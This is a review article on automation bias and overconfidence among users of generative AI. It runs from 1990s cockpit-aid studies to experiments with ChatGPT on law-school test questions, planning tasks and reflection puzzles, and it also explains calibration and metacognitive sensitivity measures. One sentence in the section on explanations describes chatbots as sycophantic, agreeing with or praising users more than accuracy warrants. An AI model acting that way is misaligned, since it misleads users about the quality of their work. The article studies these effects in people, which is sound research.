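# Automation bias and overconfidence among users of generative AI: how users' confidence compares with the quality of their work

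## What automation bias and overconfidence mean, and how they are measured

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence, even when the output is wrong. Overconfidence is a broader term for believing that one's answers, abilities or standing among other people are better than they are. Research on automation bias began in aviation, while psychologists mostly studied overconfidence by giving people quizzes and asking how well they thought they had done. Researchers now study both in people who use large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People often produce better work with a chatbot than they would alone, but they also often overestimate how good that work is. The size of the overestimate that researchers find depends a good deal on what they ask participants and what they compare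 the answers with.

### Cockpit aids in the 1990s

By the 1990s, computers in airliners calculated routes, navigated and diagnosed faults, and the industry had promoted them as a way to reduce human error. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) studied the new errors that came with this automation. They used the term for mistakes people make when an automated cue replaces their own search for information. People make errors of commission when they follow a wrong prompt without checking it or despite other evidence, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

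*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that compared people working with and without an automated aid. Eighty students flew a simple simulator. They steered with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), even though the correct readings were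 on the screen.

Trained pilots were no less prone to automation bias. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which pilots saw a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of fire, but nearly all of them shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone would not justify a shutdown.

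People who followed a prompt that the instruments contradicted might have looked at the gauges and trusted the computer more, or they might never have looked. To separate these explanations, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which the computer and the gauges disagreed about which engine to turn off, and told them how reliable each source was. The students went with the more reliable source and, on average, showed no preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that commission errors come from failing to check. The evidence is indirect, since the written scenario involved no joystick task or time pressure, but it agrees with a later review. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that complacency towards automation appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

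In another experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that neither working with a co-pilot nor seeing the word "Verify" beside each instruction reduced errors. Training that described the two kinds of error lowered commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors.

### From an alarm to a chatbot

The terms "error of commission" and "error of omission" also apply to generative AI. A lawyer who files a brief citing a case that a chatbot invented commits an error of commission, and a programmer who ships a security flaw because the chatbot's review did not mention it commits an error of omission. But a chatbot's output is usually harder to check than a cockpit alarm, which reports one state of the aircraft that the pilot can compare with a gauge. The students in Skitka's study could likewise see a correct reading at a glance. A chatbot writes the memo, the code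 or the diagnosis itself, and to check it the user usually has to find the source, run the code or redo the calculation. This can take as long as doing the work unaided.

People could also once learn something about their own competence from their finished work. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a synthesis of research on AI and self-assessment, points out that a novice's essay normally reads as if a novice wrote it. With a chatbot, a novice can hand in an essay that looks expert while understanding the subject little better than before, so anyone who judges their own competence by how the output looks will misjudge it.

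Explanations can make this worse. Koch cites experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations raised confidence in the AI's answers without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. Other work that Koch reviews found explanations useful when they let people compare the model's reasoning with their own, so the problem seems to be fluency and length more than explanation itself. Unlike fire alarms, chatbots are also sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with, validate or praise the user more than accuracy warrants.

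### Three judgments that reports often mix

After finishing a task with a chatbot, people can hold separate opinions about how good the AI is, how good they are without it, and how good the work they produced together is. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) asked for all three in experiments with law-school test questions. Participants estimated how many of 20 problems the AI would have solved alone, how many they would have solved without it, and how many they had solved using it.

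Researchers check each estimate against a different score. They can compare the estimate for the joint product with the participant's actual score, but to check the estimate for the AI they have to run the model alone on the same questions. Checking the unaided estimate requires a test without AI. Because people cannot take the same test fresh twice, researchers often use the scores of a comparison group instead. They can then judge whether participants on average overrate their unaided ability, but can say much less about any one person.

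The three opinions can also be wrong in different directions. Skitka's students underrated their aid. It announced 94% of events, and they estimated that it announced about 81%. They still followed most of its mistakes, so a modest opinion of the machine does not protect people from its errors. Koch describes a study of 249 people in which He, Kuiper and Gadiraju found that people who overrated their own competence tended to reject AI recommendations they should have accepted. "Overconfident users" may therefore be people who rely on a chatbot too much or too little. A survey question such as "Does AI improve your work?" involves all three opinions but doesn't measure any of them.

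### Overestimation, overplacement and the Dunning-Kruger effect

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguished three things that earlier research had all called overconfidence. Overestimation means believing one performed better than one did, as when a student who got three quiz answers right thinks she got five. Overplacement means believing one ranks higher than one does, as when a student thinks her score was the best in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision means being too certain of a belief. For example, when people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, the range contains the true length less than half the time.

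Overestimation and overplacement often move in opposite directions. On hard tasks people tend to overestimate their scores and yet believe they did worse than others, and on easy tasks the pattern reverses. Moore and Healy's explanation needs no vanity. After a quiz a person has only a rough impression of how it went, and sensibly blends that impression with what they expected beforehand:

estimate = w × expected score + (1 − w) × impression

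The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the impression is less reliable. Suppose someone expects to score 5 out of 10 but scores 2, and their impression of their score is right on average. With w = 0.4, their average estimate is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2, an overestimate. If they had scored 9, it would be 7.4, an underestimate. People know even less about how others did, so w might be 0.8 when they estimate others' scores. If everyone scored 2, their average estimate of others' scores would be 4.4, so they would overestimate their own score but still believe they did worse than everyone else. Researchers can therefore find the same people overconfident when they ask for a score and underconfident when they ask for a rank.

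This pull towards the middle, which statisticians call regression to the mean, is also the basis of the main objection to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the reported pattern in which the weakest performers overestimate themselves most. Kruger and Dunning described it in 1999 after dividing test-takers into quarters by score and comparing each quarter's self-assessment with its results. They argued that poor performers lack the skill they need to notice their mistakes. Critics reply that the comparison produces this pattern by itself. The simulation in *Debunking Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023) gave each of 1,154 fictional people a random test score and a random self-ranking. The bottom quarter outperforms 12.5% of people on average, but its self-rankings average 50, so it seems to overestimate itself by 37.5 points, while the top quarter seems to underestimate itself by as much. The pattern appears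 even though strong and weak performers know equally little about how they did. Real people also tend to think themselves better than average. If every self-ranking rises by 15 points, the bottom quarter's is 52.5 points too high and the top quarter's 22.5 too low, which is the lopsided shape that Kruger and Dunning explained by differences in insight. In *Unskilled, unaware, or both*, Krueger and Mueller (2002) proposed that regression to the mean and this tendency together produce the pattern, and found that the lopsidedness disappeared when they removed either one.

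The dispute is still open. Gignac and Zajenkowski reported in 2020 that people misjudged their intelligence by similar amounts at every level of ability, but Hiller (2023) traced that result to the way they had converted the answers to an IQ scale. In a reply in The Psychologist, the original research team points to evidence about people's insight into their own performance that does not depend on sorting them into quarters, such as a resuscitation class in which 36 of 95 medical students failed. For research on chatbots, a chart of quarters is therefore not reliable on its own. Fernandes and colleagues include one with a warning that it can mislead, but they base their conclusion on a statistical model that estimates skill, bias and random error separately.

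### Calibration and sensitivity

A single overall guess also doesn't show why a person overrates their total. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, note that the person may be reluctant to report a low number or may be unable to tell which answers were bad. To separate these possibilities, researchers collect a confidence rating for every answer and compute two measures from the ratings.

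Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. A well-calibrated person who reports 70% confidence on many answers gets about 70% of them right. The crudest measure of calibration subtracts accuracy from average confidence. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their correct answers from their wrong ones, regardless of how confident they are overall. A common measure of sensitivity is the AUC, the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 1 means every correct answer got a higher confidence rating than every wrong one, and 0.5 means confidence separates the two no better than chance.

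Here are two invented users who submit the same ten answers, six right and four wrong, with their confidence in each as a percentage.

| Answer | Result | Anna's confidence | Ben's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 100 | 80 |
| 2 | right | 95 | 70 |
| 3 | right | 90 | 60 |
| 4 | right | 80 | 60 |
| 5 | right | 75 | 50 |
| 6 | right | 70 | 40 |
| 7 | wrong | 85 | 80 |
| 8 | wrong | 80 | 60 |
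| 9 | wrong | 65 | 60 |
| 10 | wrong | 60 | 40 |

Anna's confidence ratings average 80% and her accuracy is 60%, so she is overconfident by 20 points. Ben's ratings average 60%, the same as his accuracy, so his gap is zero.

The AUC compares each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. A pair scores 1 if the right answer had the higher confidence, 0.5 if the two tie, and 0 otherwise. Three of Anna's right answers had higher confidence than her wrong answer 7, at 85, so its pairs score 3. Those three also had higher confidence than answer 8, at 80, and a fourth tied with it, so its pairs score 3.5. All six right answers had higher confidence than answers 9 and 10, whose pairs score 6 each. Anna's total is 18.5 out of 24, an AUC of 0.77. The pairs for Ben's four wrong answers score 0.5, 3, 3 and 5.5, which is 12 out of 24, an AUC of 0.5.

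So Ben is perfectly calibrated on average but cannot tell which of his answers are wrong. If each of them has time to recheck only two answers, Anna rechecks the two she trusts least and finds two mistakes. Ben does the same and finds one, roughly what he would find by choosing at random. Meeting the stricter standard of calibration at each confidence level would not help Ben, because someone who reports 60% confidence in every answer and gets 60% right also meets it, with an AUC of 0.5. A person can also be overconfident and still separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Fleming and Lau imagine someone who gets 60% of answers right and reports 90% confidence in every right answer and 80% in every wrong one. She is overconfident by 26 points, but her AUC is 1.

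Researchers usually calculate the AUC another way. They pick a cut-off, say 80%, and work out what share of the right answers and what share of the wrong ones have ratings at or above it (for Anna, four of six and two of four). They repeat this for every cut-off and plot the pairs of shares as a curve. The area under that curve, which gives the measure its name, equals the share from the pair-by-pair count. A general tendency to give high or low ratings does not affect the AUC, an advantage that *Measuring metacognitive performance* stresses. If Anna lowered every rating by 20 points, her overconfidence would disappear but her AUC would still be 0.77. Fernandes and colleagues measured an average AUC of 0.62 among people answering law-test questions with ChatGPT.

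Subtracting accuracy from confidence makes sense only if the confidence ratings are probabilities. Ratings on a slider from "unsure" to "certain" may not be, since people can disagree about what 80 means. The AUC also tends to rise when a task gets easier, so an AI that raises accuracy can raise the AUC without improving the person's insight. Fleming and Lau recommend measuring sensitivity relative to performance, which they call metacognitive efficiency. An efficiency of 0.7 means that 30% of the information a person had for making the decision was lost when they judged their confidence in it.

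### When following the AI is the sensible choice

None of these measures shows whether a person should have followed the AI. Suppose an AI answers two-option questions correctly 90% of the time, a user does so 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 100 questions, they agree on 58, with both right on 54 and both wrong on 4. They disagree on the other 42, and the AI is right on 36 of those. A user who always defers gets 90 right. A user who keeps their own answer in a third of the disagreements, chosen at random, loses 12 correct answers and gains 2, ending with 80. Choosing between the two answers could yield at most 96, and only if the user knew exactly which 6 disagreements they were right about. Unless the user has some ability to spot the AI's mistakes, always deferring is the best policy.

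Yet the user who always defers follows the AI on every one of its ten errors. Researchers who tested such users on only those ten questions would record a commission rate of 100% and might report severe automation bias. Overreliance, more narrowly, means following AI output when checking or ignoring it would have given a better result. Whether a case qualifies depends on what the person could have known and how much time or effort it would have taken to find out. Skitka's students could have checked the aid at a glance against instruments they knew to be perfect, so it is fair to describe their errors in following it as bias. The aid made students worse at the events it got wrong but improved their overall performance. Those with the aid got an average of 88.67 of the 100 events right, compared with 83.68 for those without it.

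To distinguish automation bias from sensible delegation, researchers need to measure the accuracy of the AI alone, of people alone and of the two together, and to show participants both correct and incorrect advice. They should also report how hard the advice was to check. The consequences of an error matter too, since a one-in-ten failure rate is tolerable in a first draft but not in a drug dose.

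Delegating well is different from judging the result well. The user who defers throughout and expects about 90 correct answers is not overconfident. If the same user expects 98, deferring was still the right choice, but the estimate is 8 answers too high.

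## Experiments comparing users' estimated scores with their real scores

Fernandes and colleagues compared estimated scores with real ones in two studies of people using ChatGPT. They posted the work as a preprint in September 2024 and published it in the February 2026 volume of Computers in Human Behavior. The second study also tested people who worked without AI, and they overestimated their scores by just as much as the ChatGPT users did. News reports have nonetheless cited the work as evidence that AI makes people overconfident.

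### Twenty law-school problems with GPT-4o

In the first study, 246 participants in the United States each answered 20 multiple-choice logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. The screen showed each problem beside a chat window with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Participants had to send the chatbot at least one prompt per problem and could send as many as they liked. After each answer they rated their confidence on a slider from "unsure" to "certain", which the researchers scored from 0 to 100. At the end they estimated how many of the 20 problems they had solved.

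On average, participants solved 12.98 problems but estimated that they had solved 16.50, which was higher than the best score in the study, 16.

The researchers also ran the chatbot alone on the problems 100 times, and it averaged 13.65. Participants using the chatbot therefore did slightly worse than the chatbot alone. They did much better than the 3,543 people without AI in a 2021 study by Jansen and colleagues, who averaged 9.45 on the same problems. Fernandes and colleagues also report that 55% of participants beat ChatGPT, but these participants all scored 14, 15 or 16, and a model that averages 13.65 must also score 14 or more on some runs.

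Participants overrated the AI as well. After the test, they guessed that it would have solved 17.74 problems alone, about four more than it did. (The answers vary too widely for a 20-point scale, so a few people must have typed numbers above 20, but the typical guess was still around 18.) They also guessed that they would have solved 11.61 problems without AI, about two more than Jansen's participants solved.

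Much of the overestimate was present before the test began. Participants expected to solve 15.96 problems with the AI's help. After a session of about 40 minutes, their estimate had risen by half a problem, although they had solved three fewer than they expected. This fits Moore and Healy's account, in which people with only a vague impression of how they did rely on what they expected.

People's confidence ratings for single answers weakly predicted whether those answers were right. The ratings averaged 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones, and the AUC, the chance that a right answer got a higher rating than a wrong one, was 0.62. For 36 of the 246 people, the ratings were no better than guessing.

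Participants sent 11,944 prompts, about three quarters of which were copies or near-copies of the problem on the screen. The researchers had made this easy by providing a button that copied each problem. When asked how they had used the chatbot, 59% of participants described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and taking the answer. Another 22% had used it to check answers they had worked out themselves, and 13% described it as a partner. The 31 people in this last group scored about the same as the heavy reliers (13.1 against 13.0) but estimated their scores higher (18.2 against 16.8), though 31 people are too few for a firm conclusion. According to Aalto University's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most participants rarely sent more than one prompt per question. The average was 2.4 per problem, so some people must have sent many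 more.

Pasting the question and accepting the answer was a reasonable way to get a good score, since always following the model would have given a score of about 13.65. But it may have left participants with little sense of which problems were hard. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that this lack of reflection helps explain why participants judged their scores so badly.

### The unaided group was just as far off

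The researchers recruited 500 people for the second study and gave half of them the chatbot. They promised a 50 pence bonus to anyone whose estimate came close to their real score, in case participants in the first study had not tried to judge themselves accurately. After exclusions, 452 people remained.

| | With GPT-4o | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| People | 245 | 207 |
| Average score out of 20 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
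| Average estimate | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimate | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| Confidence in right answers | 85.95 | 77.57 |
| Confidence in wrong answers | 82.57 | 73.04 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Using AI raised scores by 3.6 problems and estimates by 3.5, so the overestimate barely changed. People were about equally poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones with or without AI. The unaided group worked through every problem without a chatbot, so copying and pasting can't be the main reason people misjudge their scores on this test. The bonus did not help AI users either, although 50 pence is a weak incentive.

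Press coverage mostly missed this comparison. In the release, Aalto University said that half the participants had worked without AI but left out how they judged their scores. In *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, Dolan (2025) reported for the news site PsyPost that AI can improve performance while "simultaneously distorting" people's ability to assess it. The second study does not support the word "distorting", because people overestimated themselves on these problems with or without AI.

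The two groups' overestimates match less closely than the averages suggest. The researchers excluded 43 of the 250 unaided people and 5 of the 250 with AI, mostly for finishing too quickly. If people who rush also overrate themselves, the full unaided group was further off than the table shows. The 20-point limit may instead hide some overestimation among AI users, because someone who scored 13 can overestimate by at most 7 points, while someone who scored 10 can overestimate by up to 10. If the confidence slider ratings are read as percentages, which is questionable, average confidence exceeded accuracy by about 18 percentage points with AI and 27 without it.

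Whether people overestimate or underestimate their scores also depends on the test. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had access to AI predicted that they would get 37.2% of a test right, and students without it predicted 37.8%. The actual average was 51.2%, so both groups underestimated their scores by similar amounts. The students without AI greatly overestimated its effect, predicting that it would raise their scores by 25.5 percentage points when the real effect was 3.9.

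People who use AI would not necessarily overestimate their scores by four problems with a different model. GPT-4o solved 68% of these problems, and participants expected it to do better. Later models are much stronger. If the same people used a model that solved 19 of the 20 problems and they still guessed solving 17, they would be underestimating their scores.

### Bias, noise and the Dunning-Kruger pattern

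AI did seem to change which people overestimated themselves. To study this, Fernandes and colleagues fitted a statistical model with a skill level for each person and two further numbers, bias and noise, for each group:

share of problems solved = Φ(skill)

share the person thinks they solved = Φ((skill + bias) / noise)

The function Φ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, with a skill of 0 giving one half. A bias above 0 raises everyone's estimate. Noise above 1 pulls people's estimates towards the middle, as happens when they know little about how they did. Weak performers then overestimate themselves more than strong ones, who may underestimate themselves. The researchers counted a group as showing the Dunning-Kruger effect only if its bias was above 0 and its noise above 1.

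| Group | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with GPT-4o | 0.45 | 1.01 |
| Jansen's sample, without AI | 0.23 | 1.78 |
| Study 2, with GPT-4o | 0.63 | 1.13 |
| Study 2, without AI | 0.75 | 1.53 |

A weak performer with a skill of −0.5 solves about 6.2 of the 20 problems, and a strong performer with a skill of 1 solves about 16.8. With the values for Jansen's sample, the weak performer estimates 8.8, which is too high, and the strong performer estimates 15.1, which is too low. With the values for AI users in Study 1, they estimate 9.6 and 18.5, both too high. This is what the researchers mean when they write that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared.

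Study 2's result for noise is in the same direction but less clear. The same two people would estimate 11.3 and 17.5 without AI, and 10.9 and 18.5 with it. The plausible ranges for noise overlap, running from 0.93 to 1.36 with AI and from 1.18 to 1.96 without. Bias was about twice as high with AI in Study 1 but slightly lower with AI in Study 2, where the difference was well within the uncertainty. Fernandes and colleagues attribute the failure to replicate the bias result to Study 2's smaller sample. But Study 2 is better evidence on whether AI increases bias, because it recruited both groups together, while Study 1 took its comparison group from another team's experiment.

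Even with AI, the lowest scorers overestimated themselves most. In Study 1, the bottom group solved 10.8 problems on average but estimated 15.3, while the top group solved 16 and estimated 17.7. Under the model, this difference comes from a bias that everyone shares but that has less room to show near the top of the scale. More than half the participants scored between 14 and 16, and such closely grouped scores make it hard to see how self-knowledge varies with skill.

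It is also unclear whose skill the model measures. Kruger and Dunning's theory is about a person's own ability, but a score of 12 with ChatGPT might come from a poor reasoner who copied a few bad answers or from a good one who wrongly overruled the chatbot. The researchers could not tell these cases apart because they did not collect each AI user's score without AI. They acknowledge that AI may have left people "equally skilled yet unaware" instead of removing the effect.

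### Self-rated AI literacy

The evidence is thin for another result in the Aalto release, which Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, summed up as "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". After the test, AI users rated their technical understanding of AI, their ability to appraise it critically and their practical use of it on a 31-item questionnaire called SNAIL. Only technical understanding was related to overestimation in both studies, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.20. The correlations were 0.10 and 0.14 for critical appraisal, and 0.05 and 0.09 for practical use.

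A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. In Study 1, someone who rated their technical understanding one standard deviation above average would overestimate their score by about 0.8 of a problem more than the average participant. People who rated their understanding highly did not score any better. In Study 2, their confidence was also a somewhat worse guide to which answers were right, but Study 1 showed no clear link between self-rated understanding and how well confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

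The larger problem is that SNAIL measures how much people think they know. People who rate themselves highly on the questionnaire will tend to do the same when guessing their score, which could produce a correlation of this size even if knowledge had no effect. Participants also completed the questionnaire after the test, so those who believed they had done well with ChatGPT may have rated their AI skills more generously.

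Other research gives good reason not to treat self-ratings as a measure of knowledge. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) combined three studies that measured both self-rated and tested AI literacy in the same people, 2,765 in all. The pooled correlation was 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156). All three studies came from one research programme and used a different questionnaire from SNAIL, so the figure may not apply exactly to SNAIL scores. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also found low correlations among 288 current and trainee teachers in Taiwan, some of whom rated themselves well above their test results and others well below. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own generative-AI skills predicted neither how they managed their use of a chatbot nor how well they did on the task.

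It would be more accurate for Welsch to say that people who think they understand AI tend to estimate their own scores slightly higher. Researchers would have to test people's knowledge of AI, or teach them about it, to find out whether those who actually understand it do the same. Teaching may not be enough, since AI training did not protect physicians from wrong advice in a later trial.

### Choosing advice and receiving it

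Fernandes and colleagues required everyone in the AI group to use the chatbot. In everyday life people choose whether to use AI, and those who ask for help may differ from those who don't. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) reports one experiment in which people chose whether to see AI advice and another in which this was decided at random.

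In the first experiment, 200 people in the United States each planned four events, including a camping trip and a dinner party. Before planning each event, they rated their confidence in planning it from 1 to 7. They could then press a button to see a plan GPT-4 had written in advance, which was the same for everyone. The researchers had secretly deleted one important step from each of these plans, such as sending the dinner invitations. They promised $10 for the most complete plan for each event and used GPT-4 to count how many steps of a model answer each participant's plan covered.

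Participants asked for the advice 81% of the time, and many largely copied it. On a measure of textual similarity from 0 to 1, 53% of the plans written with advice scored above 0.8. Plans written with advice covered 55% of the steps in the model answer, compared with 27% for plans written without it. But only 15% of the plans written with advice included the deleted step, compared with 30% of those written without it. Leaving out the step is an error of omission like those Skitka saw in the flight simulator, although most people without advice also missed it.

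Confidence tracked quality less well among people who asked for advice. Each standard deviation of extra confidence in their own planning was associated with a plan that covered about 2 percentage points fewer steps, compared with about 2 points more among those who declined advice. Colombatto and colleagues took this as a sign that the decliners had some insight into their performance and that having the AI's output disrupted that insight. The evidence is weak, because the plausible range for decliners runs from −1.8 to 6.0 points, which includes no relationship.

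The second experiment randomly assigned 300 people to two groups. About half saw advice for two of the four events, whether they wanted it or not, and the rest never saw any. This time, people who were more confident beforehand wrote more complete plans, and the researchers detected no difference in this relationship between the groups. The comparison used only two plans per person, so it could have missed a small difference, but there was no sign that seeing the advice had made the relationship negative.

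Self-selection can explain the first result even if using AI didn't impair people's judgment. In that experiment, people who doubted their own planning were more likely to ask for advice, and among those who asked, the doubters copied more of it. The AI's plan was more detailed than what most people wrote themselves, so the least confident people handed in the longest, most complete plans, and the more confident ones lost points by writing their own. Someone who judged their own planning ability accurately could still add to the negative relationship, because the score partly measured GPT-4's work.

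Self-selection also exaggerated how much the advice helped. When people chose whether to get advice, plans with it covered 28 percentage points more of the steps than plans without it. With random assignment, the difference was 12 points (55.5% against 43.5%). The advised groups did about equally well in both experiments, but people who declined advice in the first covered far fewer steps than people who had no access to it in the second. Those who declined may have been less interested in the task, or in a hurry. A survey that compares people who use AI with people who don't can exaggerate the benefit of AI in the same way.

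Choosing to ask for help is still part of how people use chatbots. Only 25% of the plans written with assigned advice closely copied it, about half the share among people who had asked for advice. The first experiment therefore better shows how closely confidence matches quality among people who seek AI help, while the second better tests whether the help itself changes how closely they match.

In Colombatto and colleagues' second experiment, average self-confidence after the task was the same with and without advice, which supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that seeing advice raised people's confidence in themselves. Among people who saw advice, earlier confidence predicted later confidence less strongly, so those who began unsure ended a little more confident than similar people without advice, and those who began sure ended a little less confident. Average confidence in the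 AI did rise. Neither change carried over to the last event, which everyone planned without help.

### Metacognitive decoupling

Koch reviews the law-school studies alongside research on learning and reliance, and argues that the Dunning-Kruger effect is the wrong way to think about AI users. That effect relates only actual and perceived competence. Koch adds output quality and the accuracy of people's confidence, and calls it "metacognitive decoupling" when the four stop rising and falling together. As with the novice's expert-looking essay, people judge themselves by the output, so their confidence becomes a worse guide to their competence, or at least no better.

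Koch illustrates the first law-school study with a chart in which the gap between performance and self-assessment widens with AI. The chart is based on the gain of about 3 problems and the overestimate of about 4, which are different quantities, and the gap did not widen in Study 2. That result can still fit Koch's definition, which requires only that calibration gets worse or stops improving, but such a broad definition also makes the idea harder to disprove.

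The idea adds a distinction between output and understanding. A participant who solved 13 problems with ChatGPT and guessed 13 would be accurate by the measures above, yet might solve only 9 alone. Comparing estimated and real scores with AI would not reveal this. Koch's evidence comes from classroom research, in which students who had practised with one kind of chatbot did worse once they had to work without it.

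It is less certain whether people then mistake the output for their own ability. In the first law-school study, participants guessed before the test that they would solve an average of 11.64 problems without AI, and afterwards that they would have solved 11.61. Working through twenty problems with ChatGPT had not raised their opinion of their own reasoning, though it had raised their opinion of the AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by having 704 people practise fractions, most with an AI assistant that gave complete solutions on request, and then take a test without AI. On average, people predicted lower scores than they got, and their prediction errors did not differ significantly between those who had practised with AI and those who had not.

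Koch does cite one experiment that found a lasting effect on self-confidence. Li and colleagues reported that people's confidence in their own judgments moved towards the confidence that an AI expressed, and stayed there after the AI was gone. How sure an AI sounds can change people's confidence even if the quality of their work stays the same.

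## Experiments in which the AI was made wrong on purpose

When an AI is usually right, people who copy its answers usually do well, so their scores don't show whether they checked those answers. Some researchers therefore make the AI wrong on purpose. They compare people who get right answers, wrong answers or no answers from an AI, so they can separate the effect of having an answer from the effect of that answer being correct. Skitka did this with the flight simulator in the 1990s, and two teams did it with chatbots in 2026. These experiments can show how people respond to an AI's mistakes, but not how often an ordinary chatbot makes them.

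### Seven puzzles and a chatbot with hidden instructions

Shaw and Nave (2026) reported three experiments with 1,372 people in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a preprint they posted on SSRN on 11 January 2026. The experiments included 9,593 trials, and in each trial one person attempted one puzzle.

The seven puzzles came from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. Shaw and Nave used reworded versions because many people have seen the originals. Gizmodo illustrated the study with one of the original questions, which asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. The correct answer is 5 minutes, not the 100 that many people think of, because each machine takes 5 minutes to make one widget and all of them work at the same time.

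Participants with AI had a chat window running GPT-4o next to each puzzle, and they could ask it anything or ignore it. They did not know that hidden prompts controlled its answers about the puzzle on the screen. On the widget question, for example, the chatbot would answer "5 minutes" on some trials and "100 minutes" on others, chosen at random, with a short explanation either way.

In Study 1, 121 people in a laboratory worked without the chatbot and 238 worked with it.

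| | No chatbot | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Trials on which people opened the chat | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Advice followed, once the chat was open | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by about 15 when it was wrong. The 80% follow rate covers only the trials in which people opened the chat. Across all trials in which the chatbot was set to give a wrong answer, people took that answer about 42% of the time.

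The follow rate also overstates how many answers the chatbot spoiled, because the planted error was the same wrong answer that people tend to give when working alone. Without the chatbot, people got 54% of the puzzles wrong. If the chatbot made no difference when the chat stayed closed, the 14-point fall in accuracy works out at about 27 points on the trials where people opened it. So out of 100 trials on which people consulted a wrong chatbot, they followed it on about 80, but without it they would probably have got about 53 of those wrong anyway and the other 27 right.

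Participants in Study 1 rated their confidence once, at the end, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ratings averaged 77.0 with the chatbot and 65.3 without it. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not detectably less confident. But access to the chatbot also raised average accuracy, from 46% to about 51%, because the chatbot was right about half the time. If the ratings are read as percentages, overconfidence grew from about 20 points to 26, an increase roughly half as large as the increase in confidence.

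In Study 3, where participants rated their confidence in each answer, the difference almost disappeared. Confidence averaged 82.2 on puzzles with the chatbot available and 77.5 on puzzles without it, while accuracy was about 56% and 53%. Participants were overconfident by about 25 points either way, much as the law-school test-takers overestimated their scores equally with and without ChatGPT. Their confidence was also about the same whether the chatbot was set to be right or wrong, so it was a poor guide to the planted errors. Overall, though, each extra 10 points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of a right answer.

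### Time pressure, money and feedback

In Study 2, Shaw and Nave gave about half of 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle, expecting the time limit to make them rely on the chatbot more. But hurried participants opened the chat slightly less often than the others (49.9% of trials against 53.9%) and followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3% against 74.6%). The time limit lowered accuracy from 51.9% to 38.9% on puzzles with the chatbot, and from 46.9% to 32.6% on the one comparison puzzle that each participant attempted without it.

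The preprint describes accurate AI as a buffer against time pressure. This claim is based on comparing people who used the chatbot at least twice with people who hardly used it, and participants sorted themselves into those groups. When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, the time limit lowered scores by 13.5 points both without the chatbot and when the chatbot was right. Correct answers from the chatbot helped people under time pressure, but they did not reduce the effect of that pressure.

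Rewards and feedback had a clearer effect. In Study 3, about half of 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they got from the chatbot, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

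The rewarded participants still did worse with a wrong chatbot than with none. Without a chatbot, 64.2% of them solved the one puzzle they were given, but they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was set to be wrong. The control group's figures were 42.4% and 30.7%. The rewarded group's score therefore fell at least as much as the control group's, although these differences are imprecise because each person had only one comparison puzzle. It is also unclear whether the money or the feedback explains the rewarded group's better results, because Shaw and Nave only tested them together. The feedback gave participants direct evidence that this chatbot made mistakes, which people rarely get so quickly in ordinary use.

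People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes. In Study 1, each standard deviation of extra trust multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by about 3.5. Scoring one standard deviation higher on a short test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, cut those odds by about three quarters. People who enjoy effortful thinking opened the chat less often, but those who did open it were not detectably better at rejecting wrong answers. In Study 2, only trust predicted who followed the chatbot's advice.

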